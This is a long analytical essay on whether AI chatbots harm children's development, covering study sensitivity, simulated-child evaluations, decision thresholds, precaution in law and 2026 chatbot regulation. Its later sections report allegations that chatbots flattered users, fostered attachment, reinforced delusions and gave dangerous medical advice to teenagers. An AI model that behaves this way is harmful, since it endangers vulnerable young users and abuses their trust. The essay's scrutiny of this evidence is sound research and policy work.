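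This is still the most sensitive study of teenagers over time. It could reliably detect a coefficient of about 0.04, roughly equivalent to a *d* of 0.08. Unlike Orben and colleagues' model of social media use, its model doesn't separate a pupil's usual level of dependence from a change in it. It also gives one estimate for all ages, so it would miss a developmental window at age 12.

In the largest survey of young people's use of AI for emotional support, Bonnesen and colleagues surveyed 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario, Canada, once each between May 2025 and March 2026. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 21% had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships. Of these, 57.7% had emotional problems at a clinical level, compared with 29.2% of the others.

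After the team adjusted for demographic traits, loneliness, a sense of mattering to others, and use of AI for schoolwork, the problems were 26% more common among the pupils who sought emotional support. That figure could overstate or understate the harm. Bullying, for example, could both cause the problems and lead children to turn to a chatbot, which would make the figure too high. But if confiding in a chatbot makes children lonelier, adjusting for loneliness removes part of the harm. Bonnesen says the results may identify children who need more human support, and don't mean that AI is causing the struggles.

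Even if the whole 26% were harm from AI, it would account for only about 7% of the pupils with clinical-level problems, because most of those pupils had never sought emotional support from a chatbot. A teacher could still treat a pupil's report of seeking such support as a warning sign, since more than half of the pupils who had sought it were struggling.

The Ontario survey is also one of the few that can compare ages. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports that the link between this use and distress didn't differ significantly between school levels. This is mild evidence against a sharp window in the association, but there could still be one for harm. If distress drives younger children to chatbots and chatbots harm older ones, the link could look the same at every age.

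### Younger children

The Ontario pupils were about nine or older. Researchers studying younger children could start by testing trust, for instance by letting six- and eight-year-olds choose whether a parent or ChatGPT should answer a question.

A choice like this shows which source a child trusts for a particular question. Preferring ChatGPT might be sensible for a fact about planets but would be odd for a question about the family pet. Neither choice shows that using ChatGPT has changed how the child learns. A difference between the two ages wouldn't show that either, because eight-year-olds have more experience of AI as well as more developed judgement. To find an effect on development, researchers would need to give some six-year-olds more access than others, then test them at eight or ten on how well they check what they hear.

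### Simulated children

Some evaluators have tried simulating children to avoid waiting that long. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, had language models play users in four age groups, from three-year-olds to people in their twenties. The simulated users talked to six AI models for 30 simulated days, in 432 runs. An automated judge scored the AI models' replies from 0 (least safe) to 4.

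Replies to the simulated 19- to 29-year-olds scored lowest (2.64), followed by replies to the 3- to 6-year-olds (2.91). Replies to the two groups in between scored about 3.17. We can't identify a sensitive period from these scores, because other things also varied with the user's age. GPT-4o simulated the youngest and oldest users, while other models simulated the rest. Each age group also talked to a different character, such as a toy-like companion called Bobo or an emotional confidant called Sister Lucy, and the judge applied different criteria to each group.

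The paper's main claim is that short tests overestimate safety. As evidence, it reports the share of runs in which the average score so far is at least as high as the score on day 1. The share fell from 100% to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the AI model. But it would fall even if an AI's safety never changed. Suppose an AI scores 2 or 4 at random each day. Half the runs start at 4, and their average drops below 4 at the first 2. The other half start at 2, and their average can never be lower. The share therefore falls to about 50%, although the AI is as safe on day 30 as on day 1. The paper may be right about long conversations, but this measure isn't evidence for its claim.

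The larger problem is that language models determine how the simulated users change. At the end of each day, one model reads the conversation and adjusts traits such as separation anxiety by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another turns the new values into thoughts for the next day, and a third writes the child's messages. If the simulated child becomes attached to the chatbot, that reflects the models' predictions, and real people may behave differently. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people formed a relationship with a social chatbot and then lost interest because they found it less attractive and less empathetic.

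Simulated users are still useful for testing how an AI responds, because the AI's replies are real. The replies to simulated young adults scored only 1.92 for encouraging independence and 2.06 for pointing them towards other people, and a developer could act on those scores without waiting for a cohort study. The researchers present the method as a way to probe safety, not as a substitute for exposing real users.

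To test whether simulated users change as real ones do, a team could simulate a trial before its results are published, such as the one in which adults gave up AI for two weeks, and compare the predicted change in loneliness with the actual one. The prediction would have to be accurate to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation to be useful for studying small effects. A simulator that passed this test with adults would still need to be tested with children.

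### Evaluation by stage of life, and children as an early warning

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test AI against an imagined typical adult and should test it separately for each stage of life. They propose five traits that affect how easily a person comes to harm, such as the ability to stop using a product and whether the person is still learning a skill that the AI can perform for them. They also propose measures for each stage, which for teenagers include how long they take to end a conversation and how much they talk to AI compared with people.

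These measures are better suited to slow harms than a test of single replies. A company could record them in real users for years, and a rise in the share of a person's conversation that is with AI might show up long before any loss of social skill. That share would be a surrogate outcome, though, and nobody has shown that it predicts the later loss. Williams and Scurrell similarly treat their claim that handing a skill to AI does more harm while a person is still acquiring it as a hypothesis, since the evidence for the mechanism comes from adults.

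Gilly (2025), in *Children as Canaries*, suggests using children's experience as a warning for everyone else. The idea comes from toxicology, where children may react to lower doses than adults. One of Gilly's three examples is a New York school district that switched on facial recognition in May 2019, about eight months before police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a man because of the same kind of technology.

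The example compares when schools installed a system with when an adult was harmed, so it doesn't show that children were harmed first. In another example, an algorithm that predicts child maltreatment began operating in 2016, the same year that a criminal-risk algorithm for adults drew wide criticism. Gilly also accepts that adults are affected first in some areas, such as jobs. Small, delayed harms may often show up in adults first. Adults reported feeling less lonely after two weeks without AI, while a loss of social skill in a 12-year-old might not show until age 20. So far, more of the early warnings about loneliness have come from adults.

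### What each study could have detected

The table gives the smallest standardised effect that each study had an 80% chance of detecting. I calculated these from published intervals and *p* values where possible and otherwise from sample sizes, so they are approximate. In the last column, I grade whether each study could detect an effect of *d* = 0.1, an effect that appears after a year or more, and an effect confined to certain ages.

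| Study | Who | Length | Smallest detectable effect (*d*) | Result | Small / delayed / age-limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | High-school pupils, about 16 | Practice sessions | 0.22 or more | Scores 17% lower after GPT-4; no loss with hints | No / no / no |
| Fang and colleagues | Adults | 4 weeks | 0.22 between ways of talking | No difference between chatbot versions | No / no / no |
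| Zhao and colleagues | Adults | 2 weeks, then 2 more of follow-up | 0.13 | Loneliness fell by 0.10 without AI | Nearly / no / no |
| Perlis and colleagues | Adults | Under 7 months | 0.18 | No link with later depression | No / no / no |
| Folk and Dunn | Adults | 12 months | 0.12–0.18 | More loneliness on one measure, not on a broader one | No / partly / no |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Character.AI users | About a year | 0.27 | Companionship predicted lower well-being | No / partly / no |
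| Huang and colleagues | Pupils, average age 13 | Spring to autumn 2022 | 0.08 | Dependence did not predict later low mood | Yes / no / no |
| Bonnesen and colleagues | Grades 4–12 | One survey | 0.03 (association only) | Emotional problems twice as common among emotional users | Yes / no / yes, as an association |

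## How much evidence is enough to act

No study of AI so far could have detected a harm that is small, delayed and confined to certain ages, and a study that could would take years to produce results. Parents, companies and legislators have to decide what to do in the meantime, and they often confuse how probable it is that AI harms children in a particular way with how probable the harm must be to justify a particular step. The first depends on the evidence. The second, the *standard of proof*, depends on the step's drawbacks and the harm it would prevent. Two people can agree about the evidence and reasonably disagree about a ban because they weigh these differently.

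### A rule for deciding

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real. If a government acts and there was no harm, children lose *C*, the cost of acting needlessly. If it does nothing and the harm is real, they lose *B*, the loss that the step would have avoided, after subtracting what the step itself costs. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C* from acting and *pB* from doing nothing. Acting is therefore better when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

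*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If acting needlessly is as bad as failing to act on a real harm, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the harm is real, which is roughly the standard in a civil trial. A threshold of 95% makes sense only if acting needlessly is 19 times as bad as failing to act.

Suppose again that chatbots lower the mood of a million teenage users by a *d* of 0.1, which adds about 25,000 cases of depression. A mild step would be a default setting that closes the chat after an hour unless the user changes it. If it prevents a tenth of the cases, or 2,500, and the annoyance and interrupted homework are as bad as 100 cases, then *C* is 100, *B* is 2,400 and the threshold is 4%. A ban that half of teenagers obey would prevent 12,500 cases. If the lost tutoring and companionship are as bad as 10,000 cases, *C* is 10,000, *B* is 2,500 and the threshold is 80%.

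Someone who thinks the harm is 30% likely should therefore support the default and oppose the ban. The numbers are invented, and weighing lost tutoring against cases of depression is a value judgement, but anyone who supports or opposes a ban makes a similar one.

The size of the harm is uncertain too. If there is a 20% chance of 25,000 cases, a 30% chance of 5,000 and a 50% chance of none, the expected harm is 6,500 cases. The default would prevent 650 of them on average, still well above the 100 needed to justify it. The ban would prevent 3,250, far fewer than needed to justify it.

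### Waiting for data

The rule treats the decision as final, but a government can act later or change its mind. Suppose that a trial would show within a year whether chatbots cause the harm, and that a million more teenagers reach the affected age each year for ten years. The table gives the expected number of cases prevented, minus costs, compared with never acting.

| Policy | Harm 50% likely | Harm 90% likely |
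|---|---|---|
| Ban now and keep the ban | −37,500 | 12,500 |
| Wait a year, then ban only if the trial finds harm | 11,250 | 20,250 |
| Ban now, and lift the ban if the trial finds no harm | 7,500 | 21,500 |

At 90%, a permanent ban is better than doing nothing but worse than waiting a year for the trial. A ban that the government really would lift is best. At 50%, waiting is best.

If the answer takes eight years, as it might for a delayed harm, waiting gains much less (4,500 cases at 90% and 2,500 at 50%). The reversible ban gains 14,500 at 90% but loses 27,500 at 50%. So a long latency makes the first decision more important, but it doesn't always favour acting first.

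Harm that cannot be undone raises *B*, because losing a skill for life is worse than having a bad year. Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI toys in *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact*. They argue that today's babies will have passed through several sensitive periods before the first studies of babies and AI finish. Their case for caution is strong partly because most babies can get conversation from people, which keeps *C* low. It would be weaker for a baby whose carers rarely talk to her.

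Restrictions can also do lasting damage. If a restriction takes away a 12-year-old's only tutor, she may fall behind in mathematics for good. Waiting makes the harms harder to study, since each year leaves fewer unexposed children for comparison.

### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

Scientists have to estimate *p* from evidence of mixed quality. In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The table applies them to two possible harms, using the AI studies described earlier.

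| Consideration | Pupils learn less when AI gives the answers | Confiding in AI worsens mood or loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Scores 17% lower in one trial | Emotional problems twice as common in Ontario, but only 26% more common after adjustment |
| Consistency | Studies of mathematics and essay writing agree | Results differ by measure and by study |
| Specificity | Fairly good: the loss appeared with answers but not with hints | Poor: loneliness has many causes |
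| Timing | Clear, because researchers assigned the AI | Unclear: in China, low mood preceded dependence on AI |
| Dose and response | Little tested | Heavier users are lonelier, but they chose their own dose |
| Plausibility | High, since practice builds skill | Chatbots could displace friends or relieve distress |
| Coherence with other facts | Fits the fall in time spent on word problems after ChatGPT's release | Little to go on, since teenage depression rose before chatbots spread |
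| Experiment | One trial, with pupils of about 16 | Adults felt slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI |
| Analogy | Calculators, which did little harm to skills in most studies | Social media, where the harm is itself in dispute |

The evidence on learning is strong enough to justify inexpensive measures, such as giving pupils an AI tutor that offers hints rather than answers. The evidence on mood is much weaker. Neither body of evidence covers how AI exposure at age 12 affects people at age 20.

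Hill wrote that none of his nine viewpoints was indispensable, and he did not intend them as a scorecard. Most epidemiologists now make an exception for timing, since a cause has to come before its effect. His closing section, which people quote less often, is about when to act. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, and replace a suspect oil in a workplace on fair evidence. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar. The decision rule expresses the same reasoning in algebra.

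### Precaution in law

Governments have written several versions of this reasoning into law. The best-known version of the *precautionary principle* is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under this version, where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is compatible with the decision rule, which requires only that a measure be worth its cost.

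Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require whoever introduces a product to prove first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that, applied consistently, this requirement would forbid everything, since restrictions carry risks too. For example, a rule barring depressed teenagers from chatbots would fail the same test, because nobody can prove that the rule is safe.

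American pesticide law has a more exact form of precaution. Regulators usually take the highest dose that did no harm to animals, divide it by ten in case people are more sensitive than animals, and divide it by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. Since 1996, the Food Quality Protection Act has required a further factor of ten to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. If the highest harmless dose in animals were 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, the extra factor would lower the limit for people from 0.01 to 0.001.

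When data on a pesticide's risks to children are missing, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by default divides the safe dose by an extra factor of ten, which gives the maker a reason to do the studies. The EPA has often reduced or dropped this factor once it judged the data good enough. The same calculation isn't possible for chatbots because nobody has established a safe dose. But a regulator could create a similar incentive, for example by keeping memory or romantic role-play switched off for under-16s until a company supplies evidence about the feature's effects on them. Such a rule would take more from children than the pesticide rule does, because they lose nothing when their apples carry less residue.

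### What regulators knew when they cut lead in petrol

The EPA ordered the first cuts in petrol lead in 1973, six years before Needleman published his study of milk teeth. The official level of concern for children's blood lead was then 40 μg/dL. The agency knew that many people had levels near or above that, that cars put most of the lead into city air, and that lead settled in dust that children could swallow, but it could not establish what share of the lead in anyone's blood came from petrol.

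The law let the agency regulate a fuel additive that "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers sued, arguing that this required proof of actual harm. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled against them by five votes to four. It held that endangerment means a risk, and that the agency could act on a small chance of a grave harm or a larger chance of a lesser one, in effect multiplying the probability of harm (*p*) by its severity (*B*).

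After lead additives killed several refinery workers in the 1920s, a committee advising the Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol and recommended further research. For decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of that research, and the companies argued that critics should first prove harm to the public.

The cost of acting, *C*, was also fairly low in 1973. New cars were about to need unleaded petrol anyway, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean their exhaust. The EPA's first cuts, based on suggestive evidence, were moderate and phased in, which let researchers measure the effect. Between 1976 and 1980, Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third, closely tracking the amount of lead in petrol. With that strong evidence, the agency cut the permitted amount by about 90% in 1985, after estimating that the benefits would be well above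 the cost to refiners.

### Is a false alarm cheap?

Haidt and Rausch want people to judge social media by the civil standard, the preponderance of the evidence, though they acknowledge in a note that parents and legislators often use a lower one, the precautionary principle. They argue that wrongly concluding that social media is unsafe would do little harm, mainly because children would only have to wait until 16 to open accounts, while wrongly concluding that it is safe would be catastrophic. If they are right, the civil standard requires more proof than necessary. If a needless restriction does a tenth as much harm as a necessary one prevents, restriction is justified once the probability that social media is unsafe exceeds about 9%. The case for acting on weaker evidence therefore depends almost entirely on whether a needless restriction would in fact do little harm.

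The best support for an age limit comes from a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students also quit, the students would, on average, have paid for it to happen. Much of what they valued was not being left out, and a rule for everyone removes that loss. But the study looked at college students, and an age limit would apply to 12-year-olds.

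The argument doesn't apply well to chatbots, because a patient explanation of fractions is just as useful to a pupil whose classmates don't get one. Being left out matters more for graded homework, where a pupil who writes her own essay competes with classmates who have a chatbot write theirs.

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from much of the same research. They argue that the evidence doesn't justify drastic policy and that rules based on misread findings may be ineffective or harmful. They want flexible, targeted regulation instead of blanket limits on age, features or time. Both sides disclose commitments. Haidt and Rausch say they are making the case for the prosecution, and Mansfield and colleagues report that two of them contribute to a research collaboration with Meta, which they say did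 not need the company's approval.

#### Lost benefits

Haidt and Rausch report that 74% of American teenagers say social media makes them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% say it makes them feel they have people to support them. Haidt and Rausch set these answers aside because a product can be unsafe even if most users benefit. That is reasonable when estimating *p*, but the benefits belong in *C*, so a decision about a ban has to include them. For chatbots, the benefits include help with schoolwork, and conversation for depressed teenagers who get no treatment.

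#### Isolated minorities

Mansfield and colleagues cite small studies in which social media improved the well-being of LGBTQIA+ young people and helped Black teenagers develop a positive identity. *Leveraging Digital Media to Promote Youth Mental Health* also emphasises social connection for vulnerable young people. Losing this support could cause substantial harm even if most teenagers would hardly notice a ban. If 5% of a million teenagers lost their main source of support and their mood worsened by half a standard deviation, there would be about 7,300 more cases of depression. That is more than a quarter of the cases that a fully obeyed ban would prevent if the suspected harm were real. No study has measured how many teenagers would be affected in this way.

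#### Privacy

To keep children out, a company has to check everybody's age. Mansfield and colleagues quote an assessment that age-checking technologies carry "privacy, security, implementation and enforcement risks". These risks also fall on adults and on teenagers who evade the limit.

#### Ineffective rules and displaced use

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Mansfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that the ban had no effect, and a study which found that China's limits on gaming had not made heavy play less common. A rule that children evade has a smaller *B*, though these failures don't show that games are harmless.

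Suppose the ban in the earlier example also requires age checks, which do as much harm as 500 cases however many teenagers obey. If half obey, the threshold rises from 80% to 84%. If only a fifth obey, the ban prevents 5,000 cases but does as much harm as 4,500, so the threshold is 90%. Australia's account limit cut account-holding by about a fifth in its first three months, while daily use of messaging platforms rose. A ban on mainstream chatbots might similarly push teenagers to smaller apps with weaker safeguards.

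Acting on a false alarm is therefore less harmful with some measures than with others. Haidt and Rausch make a good case that most teenagers, though not all, would lose little if they had to wait longer for social media accounts. They would lose more from a ban on chatbots, because the value of chatbots depends less on whether classmates use them.

Young people's testimony would also be weaker evidence of a delayed harm from AI, because a girl who lost two points of social skill would not notice the loss. Haidt and Rausch treat young people's accounts as evidence that social media causes harm because its effects, like those of a food allergy, appear within minutes. They accept that such accounts may be unreliable for diseases like cancer that appear years later.

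### Not shown harmful, and not shown safe

Expert bodies have disagreed as sharply as the individual researchers. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares what three American organisations published on social media and adolescents in 2023 and 2024. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, and cautioned against broad restrictions. The Surgeon General's office found too little evidence that social media was sufficiently safe, and called for limits on access. The American Psychological Association concluded that social media was neither inherently harmful nor inherently beneficial.

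Together, the three reviews cited 617 different journal articles, and only four of those (0.6%) appeared in all three. That percentage understates the overlap, because the National Academies cited 527 articles and the Surgeon General only 64, so at most 64 could have appeared in all three. Four out of 64 is about 6%, which is still very low for reviews of the same subject published within about two years of each other.

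The organisations cited similar kinds of studies, and only about 17% of the articles on social media used methods that could plausibly show causation. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski therefore attribute the different advice mostly to how each organisation interpreted and presented the research. They found that the National Academies was the most open about limitations and contrary findings, and that the APA had supported a claim about infinite scrolling with a study of self-control in Mexican-American teenagers that did not examine social media. A single researcher did most of the qualitative analysis, and Przybylski is a party to the dispute, but readers can check examples such as the APA citation.

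The National Academies and the Surgeon General do not contradict each other, because a study can fail to show either harm or safety. Suppose a study estimates a harm of *d* = 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.15. It has not shown harm, because the interval includes zero, or safety, because the interval also includes 0.1, a harm large enough to matter across a population. A trial needs about 6,300 people per group to detect a harm of *d* = 0.05, and the same number to rule out a harm that large when the true effect is zero.

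When studies are too small to show either safety or harm, the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, whereas regulators usually have to show that an ordinary consumer product is harmful before they can remove it. The decision rule avoids assigning that burden by requiring an estimate of *p*, even a rough one.

### What governments and companies have done about AI

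By late 2026, American states had done much more than the federal government to regulate chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures that year. Two of the most important new laws are in California and New York.

California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, limits how long minors can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). California also requires developers to publish an annual assessment of the risks to children and submit to independent audits (Xinhua, 2026, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*).

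New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits a dozen features in companion chatbots for under-18s. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a chatbot may not claim to have emotions or a real relationship with the child, use flattery or encourage secrecy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that several categories are vague, which could lead cautious companies to remove harmless warmth as well.

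Congress had not agreed on a law. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed child safety bills in June. A Senate committee advanced four rival proposals, which also cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators had called the House version "toothless".

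The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and children in 2025. By autumn 2026 it was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over wider risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for young users. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls. The suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Character.AI had already ended open-ended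 chats for under-18s.

Most of this action responds to acute harm. California named its chatbot law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Cases like this are good evidence for crisis alerts, which cost little and can save a life, but they provide almost no evidence about slow changes in mood or social skill. The British government's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026) similarly distinguishes severe harms to individuals, which need urgent attention, from average effects, which matter for policies that apply to everyone.

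Some provisions would also affect slow harms, but the evidence for them is thinner. The experiments on friendly and flattering chatbots have not shown that removing either trait makes teenagers better off. No study has found a number of minutes of use at which harm begins. A time limit would not affect most teenagers, since the typical young user in the device records spent only seconds a day on AI apps. It would restrict a few heavy users, who may be the most at risk or the most in need of company.

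Critics object more to blanket rules than to protections for specific harms. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) opposes age verification and bans but supports transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Mullin (2026) objects to a federal bill on civil-liberties grounds in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

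### Steps that can be undone and that produce data

The easiest steps can also help show whether there is harm. A company that has to limit teenagers' sessions could randomly set the default at one hour for some accounts and two hours for others, and ask consenting users a few questions about mood every month. This would measure only how the choice between those two limits affects the individual user. To include the effects of classmates' use, a state could introduce a rule in randomly chosen school districts a year before the others.

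Researchers could use the start of New York's law as a natural experiment by surveying teenagers there and in neighbouring states before January and again afterwards. The laws themselves will produce less useful data. New York's complaints website will collect only harms that somebody notices. The law also requires companies to delete the data they use to verify age, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, which protects privacy but makes sensitive periods harder to study. Legislators could let consenting families keep a protected record of the child's age and exposure for later research. California's audits could report every year, in the same form, how many minors use a chatbot late at night or for several hours a day.

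A burdensome restriction should have an expiry date, and should end sooner if studies produce a result specified in advance. A legislature might let a ban on companion chatbots lapse after three years unless it votes to renew it, and commit to lifting it earlier if trials rule out a harm larger than 0.05 standard deviations. South Korea's gaming curfew lasted ten years, although research suggested it had no effect.
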